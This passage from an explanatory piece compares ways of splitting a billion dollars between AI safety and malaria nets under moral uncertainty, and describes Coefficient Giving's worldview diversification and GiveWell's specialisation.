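| Parliament, simple vote | All to nets |
| Parliament, bargaining | Probably a share to each |
| Split in proportion to credence | $100 million to AI safety, $900 million to nets |

Of these methods, only expected moral value makes AI safety dominant at a 10% credence. Under that method, raising the number of future lives from 10^14 to 10^24 multiplies AI safety's lead by ten billion, but it doesn't change the proportional split. The empirical numbers can still matter more than the choice of method. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and the billion removes a hundredth of that risk, both worldviews favour AI safety, so it gets all the money under every method in the table.

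Critics object that splitting the money wastes most of its value if one worldview is right. If returns are proportional to spending, the proportional split gives up nine-tenths of what AI safety could have achieved on the total view. Defenders of the split can reply that putting everything behind one worldview is too risky when they might choose the wrong one, and that diminishing returns make the loss from splitting smaller.

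Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, splits its money across causes. In 2016 it described its approach as "worldview diversification", which means putting substantial resources behind each worldview it finds plausible. That could explain its roughly equal budgets for AI safety and global health in 2026, though it also cites the money it expects to have and a shortage of staff for its AI work. Other funders specialise, as GiveWell does in global health and poverty.

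A funder could split its money evenly because it gives each worldview a share, or because it holds a single worldview and expects diminishing returns. Either way, a funder that thought health grants were thousands of times less valuable than AI safety grants would have a strong reason to save the billion until it could hire more people to spend it on AI safety.
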